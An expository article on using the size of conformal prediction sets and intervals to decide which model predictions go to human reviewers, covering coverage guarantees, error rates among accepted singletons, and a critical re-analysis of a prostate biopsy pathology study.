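# Using the size of conformal prediction sets and intervals to decide which predictions people review

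## How prediction sets are built and used to route cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a model's predictions are. Instead of the single label an ordinary classifier gives each case, it returns a prediction set, which is a list of labels or, where the answer is a number, an interval of values. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, and the sets then contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, which is at least 90% when α = 0.10. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. It works with any model, however accurate, and assumes little about the data.

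A doctor can act on a set that contains one diagnosis, but a set of five mostly means that more work is needed. Researchers in medicine, robotics, drug screening and other fields have therefore proposed using the size of the set, or the position of its ends, to divide work between software and people. Accepted cases are those whose predictions are used without human review, and escalated cases go to a reviewer. The nine-in-ten guarantee applies to all cases together, but the errors that nobody catches are among the accepted ones. How far the guarantee holds for accepted cases depends on how the sets are built.

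### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It divides the labelled data in two. The model trains on one part, and the other part, the calibration set, serves only to decide how large the prediction sets must be. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe for a classifier that outputs an estimated probability for each label:

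1. Train the model on the training part, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each calibration case, compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. Here it is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the n calibration scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff. The half-brackets mean rounding up.
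4. For a new case, score every possible label as if it were the true one, and keep each label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 0.90 × 100 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, a label stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

For a sharp photograph of a squirrel, the model assigns a probability of 0.93 to "fox squirrel", 0.04 to "marten" and 0.03 to everything else. Each label's score is one minus its probability. Only "fox squirrel", at 0.07, scores below the cutoff, so the set holds one label. For a second photograph, in which a branch hides half the animal, the model assigns 0.41 to "fox squirrel", 0.28 to "marten", 0.19 to "beaver" and 0.12 to "weasel". The scores are 0.59, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.88. The first three are below the cutoff, so the set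 holds "fox squirrel", "marten" and "beaver".

The "+ 1" in the formula raises the cutoff slightly as a precaution, because the error rate on a finite calibration set is only a noisy estimate of the rate on future cases. With 100 calibration cases, the cutoff would be the 91st smallest score instead of the 90th, which a naive count would give. With eight cases, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every possible label.

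Numeric predictions follow the same four steps with a different score. The simplest score is the distance between the prediction and the true value. It gives an interval of the prediction plus or minus the cutoff, so every interval has the same width. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this far from ideal when some cases are noisier than others, and describe two common alternatives. One divides the distance by an estimate of how noisy the case is, so noisier cases get wider intervals. The other, conformalized quantile regression, starts with a model that predicts a low and a high quantile of the outcome, then moves both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount. Routing cases by interval width requires an adaptive score like these, because a width limit applied to equal-width intervals would accept either every case or none.

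The 1 − α coverage guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If the score in a two-label problem is pure noise and α = 0.10, each label enters the set with probability 0.9, independently of the other. About 81% of sets then contain both labels, 18% contain one and 1% are empty. The true label is in 90% of the sets, as guaranteed, but a one-label set is right only half the time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that sets are small for easy inputs and large for hard ones only to the extent that the scores rank inputs by how wrong the model is on them.

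### Why the sets contain the truth nine times in ten

The proof depends on how the new case's score, computed with its true label, ranks among the 99 calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when this score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the 90 lowest of all 100 scores. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, the probability that the set contains the true label is 90/100.

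In general, when no two scores tie, the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability. Statisticians call this marginal coverage because it is an average over which cases landed in the calibration set and which case came next.

The argument assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint probability unchanged. This assumption is needed at just one step, to show that the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. The argument holds regardless of the model's quality.

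The cutoff comes from separate calibration data because a model fits its own training cases more closely than new ones. Training cases therefore get lower scores, and a cutoff based on them would exclude the true answer from the prediction set too often. The cutoff can also be wrong if a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a new scanner, because this year's cases can no longer be treated as exchangeable with last year's.

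Coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. For independent draws and untied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of long-run coverage across calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A user with an unlucky calibration set could therefore have 85% coverage for as long as they use it. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

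### Three rules for routing

Most proposals use one of three rules to decide whether to accept or escalate a case. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) treats all three as instances of the same statistical problem.

The simplest rule for label predictions is to accept a case if its set contains exactly one label. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses this rule for a system in which several agents debate a question. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If more remain, a human expert receives the shortened list, which shows that the system is uncertain and which answers are still plausible. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies the rule to cases with two possible labels, violation and no violation, where a set with one label means "Proceed" and a set with both means "Review".

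When neither label passes the cutoff, the method adds the more probable one so that the set is never empty. A case that fitted neither label therefore becomes a singleton, and the rule does not send it for review.

Every set of two or more labels may take up a person's time, so some researchers try to produce fewer of them. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that balance average size against the chance of containing more than one label. The method can often cut the share of non-singletons substantially, for example by 20%, while average size grows only slightly. This saves reviewers' time but does not by itself make the additional accepted cases any safer, because the guarantee is still an average over all sets.

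When a model predicts a number, one rule is to accept predictions whose intervals are narrower than a fixed limit and send the rest for review. If a doctor needs to know the effect of a blood-pressure drug to within 8 mmHg, the rule accepts a predicted fall of 10–15 mmHg but sends a predicted fall of 5–25 mmHg to a colleague for review.

The remaining rule accepts an interval that lies wholly on one side of a threshold. Suppose the drug is worth prescribing only if pressure falls by more than 5 mmHg. An interval of 8–30 mmHg passes despite its width, because every value in it supports prescribing. The narrower interval of 4–6 fails because it includes values that would change the decision. Missing the true value is also less serious under this rule than under a width limit. If the true fall is 35 mmHg, the interval of 8–30 misses it, but prescribing is still right. The decision is wrong only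 if the true value is on the other side of the threshold from the interval.

### What an average of 90% leaves open

The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 cases in which the sets deliver exactly what α = 0.10 promises.

| Group | Cases | Sets containing the truth | Sets missing it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 780 | 20 | 97.5% |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

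The rank argument doesn't rule this out. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's 95% intervals contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score in the squirrel example, one minus the probability of the true label, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. They recommend a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, which reduces the imbalance.

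The harm from the 80 misses depends on the routing. If the hard cases mostly get large sets, people will review them, but if the model is confident and wrong about them, their sets will be small and no one will review them.

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can offer a useful guarantee of 90% coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. Such a guarantee would let each patient rely on the figure whatever their age and history. When a feature varies continuously, however, no calibration case matches a new patient exactly, and a finite sample cannot rule out the outcome jumping to any value at that exact point. A method that guarantees coverage under every possible distribution therefore has to allow for every value.

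Angelopoulos and colleagues state that, with continuous features, any such method does no better than one that ignores the data and returns the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise. This holds even when the data are smooth and well-behaved, because the method cannot determine that they are.

A weaker guarantee is possible, but it requires wider intervals. Barber and colleagues considered 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to get it is to build 99.5% intervals for everyone. Even if the 0.5% of cases that are misses all fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve this guarantee with substantially narrower intervals.

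If a hospital wants 90% coverage both for patients under 25 and for older patients, it can define those groups in advance and compute a separate cutoff from each group's calibration cases. The rank argument then holds within each group, provided that each has enough calibration cases. For differences that nobody thought to name, the fallback is to measure how far a method falls short, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software for estimating this. Theorists are still working on this problem. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) starts from the observation that a method can have correct marginal coverage and still fail systematically in some regions.

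Routing calls for something in between, a guarantee that holds for the accepted cases but not necessarily for every possible subgroup. This is called selection-conditional coverage, which means that among the cases a given rule selects, the sets contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α.

Marginal coverage only loosely bounds the miss rate among the cases a rule accepts. Misses make up at most a share α of all cases, so if the rule accepts a share p, the miss rate among accepted cases can be as high as α/p. With α = 0.10, that rate could reach 20% if the rule accepts half of the cases and 100% if it accepts a tenth.

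The rank argument fails for accepted cases because the new case has passed a test that many calibration cases would have failed, so it is no longer equally likely to take any place among the hundred. Jin and Ren cite earlier work on drug discovery by Jin and Emmanuel Candès, in which more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong although α was 0.01. To correct this, Jin and Ren recalibrate using only the calibration cases that are still exchangeable with the new one after selection.

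*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) explains why 95% may no longer be fair odds for a case once its prediction set is known. The 95% guarantee describes the procedure before anyone sees its output. In a problem with two labels, a set that contains both is certain to be right, and an empty set is certain to be wrong. Because routing depends on the set, in a two-label problem it sends reviewers exactly the sets that cannot be wrong and leaves all the misses among the other cases.

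### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has a different meaning in much of the older work on when a model should abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability that the model does not reject an input, and trades it off against the error rate on the inputs the model accepts. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise judges classifiers by how accuracy changes as coverage falls. In this work, "80% coverage" means that the system answers 80% of cases, whereas in conformal prediction it means that 80% of the sets contain the true answer. "Automation rate" is a clearer term for the share of cases accepted.

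Conformal coverage and the automation rate usually trade off. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 raises coverage but enlarges the sets, so fewer are singletons or narrow intervals and the automation rate tends to drop. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets a target for both. One threshold determines which cases the system accepts, a second sets how large their prediction sets are, and the method searches for the pair that meets both targets with the smallest sets.

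## Accepting only one-label predictions in two-class problems

With two possible labels, a prediction set can contain one label, both or neither. Only a set with one label gives a usable answer, since a set with both rules out neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a two-class conformal predictor as a classifier that may abstain. It accepts one-label predictions and sends all other cases for human review.

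Classifiers that abstain go back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) minimizes the error rate at a given rejection rate by rejecting cases whose most likely label has a probability below some threshold. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the general relation between the two rates. The rejection rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a trained model's often aren't, and the conformal version doesn't assume that they are.

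### The error rate among singletons

A set with both labels always contains the truth and an empty set never does. The law of total probability splits the overall miss rate α accordingly:

α = 1 × P(empty) + P(miss | singleton) × P(singleton) + 0 × P(both)

Solving for the middle term gives the error rate of the accepted predictions:

P(miss | singleton) = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton)

This equation is exact if the sets miss the true label at a rate of exactly α, which requires breaking ties between equal scores at random. Without random tie-breaking, the sets may miss slightly less often, and the right-hand side is an upper limit.

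Suppose α = 0.05 and 1,000 cases yield 600 singletons and 400 two-label sets. On average, 50 sets omit the true label. All 50 are singletons, because a two-label set contains both classes, so 8.3% of the accepted predictions are wrong, although the user asked for 5%. If 30 of the 400 sets sent for review are instead empty, they account for 30 of the 50 misses. The other 20 are among the 600 singletons, which gives an error rate of 3.3%.

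Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* that the error rate among singletons is almost guaranteed to exceed α. This is true when empty sets are rare. Rearranging the formula shows that the singleton error rate exceeds α exactly when the share of empty sets among escalated cases is below α. In the second batch, 30 of the 400 escalated cases (7.5%) are empty sets, so the singleton error rate is below 5%.

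A system that fills each empty set with the more likely label, like one in the previous section, loses part of this protection. Here it would accept 630 cases. If the more likely label is wrong in 10 of the 30 filled sets, the errors rise from 20 to 30, which is 4.8% of the accepted cases.

### What an empty set means

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap near it or the model is too simple to follow the boundary between them. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues read a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty.

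With the most common score, one minus the model's probability for the label, empty sets mark ambiguous inputs rather than novel ones. The probabilities of the two labels add up to one. If the cutoff is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set, and at least one label always has that, so no set is empty. If the cutoff is 0.4, a label needs at least 0.6, which only one label can have, so no set holds both. Whether empty sets or two-label sets occur depends mainly on whether the model's error rate is above or below α. Any empty sets go to the cases with probabilities closest to one half. A very unusual input gets a one-label set, and is therefore accepted without review, if the model assigns one label a probability of 0.99.

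Detecting novel cases requires a score computed separately for each label, such as the distance to the nearest training example with that label. A case far from every example can then get an empty set, while one close to examples of both classes gets two labels. Only a score like this could produce the batch above, which has both 30 empty sets and 370 two-label sets.

Researchers have disagreed about whether empty sets are desirable. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) uses them deliberately, whereas earlier work had tried to avoid them. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, call empty sets "superefficient". When two methods produce the same number of multi-label sets, one of their criteria favours the method with more empty sets. They argue that a warning about an unusual case is useful and that false alarms are rare by design. Hendrickx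 and colleagues describe another option, a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the model. The filter works with any model and seems the safer choice for a system with a probability score.

Johansson and colleagues tested conformal classifiers with the probability score on ten two-class data sets. Because this score doesn't produce empty and two-label sets together, the average set size is enough to work out the share of each, and the formula then gives the error rate among one-label sets. The table shows the results for their random forests on two of the data sets, one on credit risk in Germany and one on chess endgames.

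| Data set | α | Two labels | Empty | Singletons | Error among singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.01 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| German credit | 0.05 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| German credit | 0.10 | 56% | 0% | 44% | 23% |
| Chess endgames | 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Chess endgames | 0.05 | 0% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The credit model misclassifies about a third of cases. At α = 0.05, about one in five accepted predictions is wrong. Cutting α to 0.01 lowers that error rate by much less than a factor of five, because the number of accepted predictions falls almost as fast as the number of wrong ones.

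The chess model is wrong on only 15 cases in 1,000. At α = 0.05, the method has to leave the true label out of 50 sets in 1,000. The model makes too few errors to reach that number, so about 45 of the sets are empty. About 10 of the model's 15 errors end up in those empty sets, which lowers the error rate among singletons, but reviewers also receive about 35 cases that the model got right.

### A bound for any acceptance rule

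With more than two classes, a set of several labels can also miss the truth, and the formula no longer applies. The looser bound from the previous section still does. For any acceptance rule and any number of classes,

P(miss | accepted) = P(miss and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ α / automation rate

The rule could accept singletons, or it could accept every set up to some size limit, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes.

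In a two-class problem without empty sets, the bound equals the error rate among singletons. The bound is loose when many of the misses fall on escalated sets. Suppose that a ten-class problem also yields 600 singletons in 1,000 cases at α = 0.05, and that 30 of the 50 misses fall on sets of several labels. The error rate among singletons is then 3.3% (20 of 600), but the bound is still 8.3%, and without labelled cases the user can't tell how far the error rate is below the bound.

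The bound is also awkward for planning. A lender who wants to automate 60% of decisions with at most 5% errors might work backwards and set α = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. But fewer than 60% of predictions may be singletons at this lower α, and the lender would then have to lower it again. On the German credit data, this search does not come close to 5% at any of the three levels in the table.

Johansson and colleagues start from the automation rate instead. Each case has a smallest α at which its prediction set no longer contains both labels, and they accept the cases with the lowest values. If they accept m of the n cases in a batch and the last one accepted has the value α, they estimate the error rate as nα/m, which is α divided by the automation rate. When they accepted 30% of the German credit cases, the estimated error rate was 19.0% and the actual rate was 19.5%. An ordinary random forest's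 probabilities implied an error rate of 8.6% for its own most confident 30% of cases, but the actual rate was 19.2%.

Across all ten data sets and rejection rates from 10% to 90%, the conformal estimates for random forests were off by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Estimates from Platt scaling, a standard way to correct a model's probabilities, were off by 1.0 point, and those from the uncorrected probabilities by 4.6. The conformal estimate doesn't account for empty sets, so it would be too high at levels where many appear. It also needs a batch of cases, so it can't be used when decisions must be made one at a time. García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas (2024), in *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction*, extended the approach to more than two classes and tested it on six data sets.

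### Why a fixed calibration set needs a second parameter

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found the singleton formula in a 2016 paper by Henrik Linusson and others, but they object to how people used it. They argue that the 2016 paper, a 2018 follow-up by the same group, and the work of Johansson and colleagues all state error rates that are not quite correct for their setting, and that the formulas differ from paper to paper.

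The formula is exact in an online setting, where the true label arrives after each prediction and is added to the data before the next one. Misses then occur independently, each with probability α. Linusson and others used split conformal prediction, where an unrepresentative calibration set affects every later prediction. The 2016 formula is therefore approximately right for a large calibration set but can be quite inaccurate for a small one.

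Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, handles this with a second parameter, δ, the permitted probability of drawing a bad calibration set. The guarantee becomes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run miss rate is at most α. To obtain it, the user runs the method at a stricter level:

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of calibration cases. With α = δ = 0.05 and 5,000 cases, α′ is about 0.033. With 599 or fewer, the subtraction leaves no positive value, so the method has to return both labels every time.

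Vovk calls this formula somewhat crude and also gives an exact version, based on the binomial distribution, that needs much less data. With 500 calibration cases, α′ = 0.034 is strict enough. The smallest workable calibration set has 59 cases, but the method then excludes a label only if that label scores worse than all 59.

For singletons, the two-parameter guarantee gives

P(miss | singleton) ≤ (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton), with probability at least 1 − δ

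where both shares are those the method produces at the stricter level α′. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues print α′ in the numerator in place of α. Their derivation doesn't support that, because the guarantee limits the miss rate to α, and for roughly half of all calibration sets the miss rate will be above α′. The difference matters. With 5,000 calibration cases, 60% singletons and no empty sets, the correct limit is 8.3%, while the printed version would promise 5.4%.

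### Estimating the error rate without labels

The formula uses only α and the shares of empty sets and singletons, which a user can count before anyone has checked an answer. For a batch of n new cases with e empty sets and s singletons, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues estimate the error rate among singletons as (nα − e)/s. For the batch with 30 empty sets, the estimate is (50 − 30)/600, or 3.3%. A user can repeat the calculation at many values of α and choose among them.

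Because the estimate uses no labels, its information about errors comes entirely from the assumption that the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. If a new scanner makes the model more confident and less accurate, singletons might rise from 600 to 800 in 1,000. With no empty sets, the estimate then falls from 8.3% to 6.3% even though the true error rate has risen.

Every empty set is a miss, so the share of empty sets should not exceed α except by chance. If 90 sets in a batch of 1,000 are empty at α = 0.05, the estimated error rate for one-label predictions is negative, which suggests that the data have changed.

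The estimate also combines both kinds of error, although a doctor will usually care more about missed diseases than about false alarms. Calibrating each true label separately controls the error rate for each label, but the user then can't count the singletons among patients who are ill, because nobody yet knows which patients those are. Linusson and others used a cautious figure that assumes no empty sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest taking the shares from the training data. The estimate is easier to make for groups that the user can see, such as men and women in a test for Alzheimer's disease, since each group has its own n, e and s.

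### Error-reject curves

Plotting the error rate among accepted cases against the share rejected, for every α, gives an error-reject curve. If errors are very harmful, a user can choose a tolerable error rate and read off the rejection rate it requires. If reviewers are scarce, the user can set the rejection rate to match their capacity and read off the resulting error rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends the second approach when the cost of a review can't be estimated but reviewing speed is the limiting factor.

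Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew these curves for three data sets. The most instructive, on whether chemicals biodegrade, has 1,055 examples. They used full conformal prediction, which recomputes the scores for each new case and each candidate label instead of setting calibration cases aside. The score was the distance to the nearest example with the same label. In each run, they started with 100 labelled examples and predicted 200 more. They repeated this 100 times, reshuffling the data each time.

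No value of α made more than about 40% of the sets singletons, so the rejection rate could not go below about 0.6. This is because each case has a singleton set only over a certain range of α. Below that range its set holds both labels, and above it the set is empty. If the ranges for different cases overlap little, no single α can turn most of the sets into singletons, and raising α past the best point only replaces two-label sets with empty ones. The curve of error rate against rejection rate therefore doubles back, so some rejection rates have two error rates. The smaller α is the better choice because it gives the lower error rate.

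This minimum rejection rate depends on the score as much as on the data. With the probability score, a user can always reach a rejection rate near zero by setting α close to the model's error rate, but will then accept nearly all of the model's errors.

The second experiment used a random forest to detect spam in a set of 4,601 emails. It was repeated 1,000 times, with 500 emails for training, 500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only by rejecting more predictions than a user would accept. The third experiment used 20,640 California housing records and imitated a working system, in which the true labels arrive after each batch and join the training data. Over ten batches, the training set grew from 200 cases in steps of 100, while the calibration set stayed at 300. The estimates became noisy at high α because empty sets are common there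 and few singletons remain to average over.

Both split experiments have fewer calibration cases than Vovk's simple formula requires at α = δ = 0.05. They illustrate how the estimate behaves on average over many reshufflings, which is weaker than a guarantee for one hospital or mail server with one calibration set.

### Sets designed to be singletons

If the error bound is α divided by the automation rate, producing more singletons should lower it. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* produces more singletons than the ordinary probability score. The table compares the two at α = 0.05 on ImageNet photographs, microscope images of kidney cells, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each bound is α divided by the reported share of singletons.

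| Data and model | Multi-label sets, ordinary | Multi-label sets, optimised | Error bound, ordinary | Error bound, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 46.6% | 37.0% | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 22.4% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Kidney cells, ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 63.8% | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 58.7% | 15.4% | 12.1% |

For ResNet152, the average set grew from 2.27 to 2.48 labels. The setting λ controls how much weight the method gives to average set size. When λ is zero, every set contains either the single most likely label or all the labels. Once a case has to go to a reviewer, adding every remaining label carries no further penalty and guarantees that the set includes the correct one. For ResNet152, the share of multi-label sets then drops to 24.9%, but each of those sets gives the reviewer all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

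In a two-class problem, the ordinary probability score already produces "the top label or all labels" when the model's error rate is above α. The method therefore changes little there, and its gains come from problems with three or more classes.

Lowering the bound on the error rate doesn't necessarily lower the error rate itself, however. With λ at zero, the multi-label sets always contain the true label, so every miss falls on a singleton and the error rate among accepted ResNet152 predictions equals the bound, 6.7%. With the ordinary score, the bound was 9.4%, but the error rate was lower than that because some misses fell on sets that went to reviewers. The paper groups the ordinary sets by size and reports that coverage in the worst group was about 20 percentage points below 95%, which means that those sets missed the true label about a quarter of the time. They must be larger sets,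 because singletons make up over half of all cases and that many misses among them would have pushed the overall miss rate far above 5%.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 misses in 1,000 cases fell on such sets. The ordinary score would then leave 20 errors among 534 singletons (3.7%). Optimising fully for singletons would raise this to 50 among 751 (6.7%), even though the bound would fall. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many errors the ordinary singletons contain, which must be measured on labelled cases.

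## Prostate biopsies: flagging uncertain diagnoses for pathologists

To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist checks each core for cancer and grades how aggressive any cancer looks on a scale from 1 to 5. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that detects and grades cancer from digital images of the biopsies and uses conformal prediction to choose which ones a pathologist should check. The paper's tables let readers calculate how often the accepted cancer diagnoses were wrong.

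### Calibrating each diagnosis separately

The training and calibration data were 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men aged 50–69 in a Stockholm screening trial. The team trained the model on 6,951 of these biopsies and used the other 837, from 123 men not in the training set, for calibration. The team then tested the system on 3,059 biopsies from 676 men, in six groups that ranged from routine Stockholm biopsies to rare tissue types and slides from other hospitals.

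Olsson and colleagues calibrated their conformal predictor separately for each diagnosis, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. A new biopsy's prediction set includes "cancer" unless the model's probability of cancer is unusually low compared with the 366 known cancers. The same rule, using the benign biopsies, determines whether the set includes "benign". The system accepts sets with one label and flags those with both or neither as unreliable, for a pathologist to review.

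The team set α = 0.001 for cancer detection, but the calibration set is too small to guarantee that error rate. By the rank argument, a new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of looking less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers. Even a method that drops the label "cancer" only in that case will miss 0.27% of cancers on average. For benign tissue, the figure is 1 in 472, or 0.21%. A guarantee of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration cases for each diagnosis, and with fewer, the standard formula returns both labels every time. The system still returned single labels, apparently because it used the share of calibration cases with worse scores without the "+ 1" correction.

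Those averages also depend on the calibration set being typical. If the biopsies were independent, a calibration set with 366 cancers would have only about a 31% chance of giving a long-run miss rate of 0.1% or lower. But each man contributed about seven biopsies, which resemble each other more than biopsies from different men do, so the calibration set holds less information than the same number of independent biopsies would.

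### Errors per accepted biopsy

On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, the model alone made 14 mistakes. With conformal prediction, 618 biopsies received only the correct label, 175 (22%) received both labels, and one cancer received only the label "benign". The paper reports an error rate of 1 in 794, or 0.1%. But the system gave a single diagnosis for only 619 biopsies, so the error rate among those is 1 in 619, or 0.16%.

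The choice of denominator matters much more for a group of 179 biopsies with atypical tissue, which included rare cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer. The model alone misdiagnosed 44 of them. With conformal prediction, the system flagged 143 (80%) and misdiagnosed three of the other 36. The paper reports these errors as 2%, which is their share of all 179 biopsies, but one in twelve of the accepted diagnoses was wrong.

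| Biopsies | Total | Errors, model alone | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Errors / total | Errors / accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 794 | 14 (1.8%) | 619 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Atypical tissue | 179 | 44 (24.6%) | 36 | 3 | 1.7% | 8.3% |

Both rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the atypical group runs from about 2% to 22%, and the one for the ordinary group has an upper limit of 0.9%.

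Of the 36 accepted biopsies of atypical tissue, 34 were cancers and two were benign glands. The system recognised 33 of the cancers but labelled the other one benign, and it labelled both benign biopsies as cancer.

Dividing errors by all biopsies counts each flagged case as a success before anyone has examined it, so a system that flagged everything would have an error rate of zero. Olsson and colleagues compare their system's 0.1% error rate with the 2% reported for pathologists, but the pathologists had to diagnose the hard biopsies too. On atypical tissue, the system's reported error rate of 2% would suggest that it matches a pathologist, but the diagnoses it didn't flag were wrong about four times as often as that rate implies.

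A hospital deciding whether to leave a biopsy unread needs the error rate among accepted cases, because that is the risk to the patient. The rate of unreviewed errors among all biopsies is useful for estimating yearly totals. At 1 in 794, a laboratory that handles 10,000 biopsies a year like the ordinary ones would have about 13 unreviewed errors, plus any mistakes pathologists make on the flagged cases.

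Flagging removed many errors. The atypical group included 36 biopsies with adenosis, a benign condition that the model alone mistook for cancer 16 times, and the system flagged all 36. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but this overstates the gain in reliability because the system also made fewer diagnoses. The error rate among the diagnoses it made fell about threefold, from 25% to 8%.

The results for the atypical biopsies also show that the guarantee failed. With a miss rate of 0.27% and an automation rate of 20%, the error rate among accepted cases would be at most about 1.3%, but it was 8.3%. The paper describes an empty set as the typical sign of an unfamiliar case, yet none of the 179 biopsies received one. This fits the earlier point that scores based on the model's probabilities are better at detecting uncertain predictions than unfamiliar cases.

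Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, cite the prostate study as an incorrect use of conformal prediction because the method does not control the accuracy of one-label sets (singletons). This criticism is too strong when there are only two diagnoses, because the singleton formula then does limit the error rate if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. They also object that singletons are simply the cases on which the model is most confident. This is harder to answer, since the rule in the prostate system amounts to two thresholds on the probability of cancer. They would instead choose a confidence threshold by directly measuring accuracy among the accepted cases, which can require thousands of labelled images.

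For grading, the singleton rule may not have lowered the error rate. Olsson and colleagues set α = 0.33 because specialists had earlier defined consensus as agreement by two-thirds of a panel. Of 354 cancers, 174 received only the correct grade, 72 received a larger set containing it, 10 received an empty set and 98 received a non-empty set without it. Olsson and colleagues don't report how many of those 98 sets were singletons. If all 98 were, 36% of the accepted grades were wrong, compared with 33% for the model alone.

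### Detecting a new scanner or laboratory

Laboratories stain tissue differently and scanners reproduce colours differently, so biopsies from another hospital may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Olsson and colleagues used conformal prediction to detect such differences. For each new source of slides, they plotted the share of prediction sets that missed the true label against α. If the cases are exchangeable, this share should stay close to α. They also compared the predictions for the calibration set with those for the new source using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

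They tried three sources:

- 449 slides scanned on a brand of scanner that they had left out of training
- 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory with a different scanner
- 1,220 slides from Stavanger in Norway, where the laboratory, the scanner and the pathologists who made the reference diagnoses were all different

All three failed the test. The 449 slides passed when the team used scans from the same brand of scanner as the training images, which suggests the scanner caused the failure.

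The sample sizes in the paper's abstract (49 for the new scanner, 10 for the other Stockholm laboratory and 12 for Stavanger) are estimates of how many biopsies the test needs to detect each change. They come from repeatedly drawing small random samples from these larger sets. With 10 biopsies, the two distributions must differ by roughly 40 percentage points at some level before the result is significant, and with 49 by roughly 20 points. Ten were enough for the other Stockholm laboratory because the change there was very large. The test could easily miss a smaller change, so a normal result on 10 biopsies is weak evidence that a new laboratory is safe.

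Random sampling also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Each man in the ordinary Stockholm test group contributed six or seven biopsies, so the first ten biopsies at a new hospital might come from only two patients. The hospital could then get a false alarm because those two patients were unusual, or miss a real change because they were ordinary.

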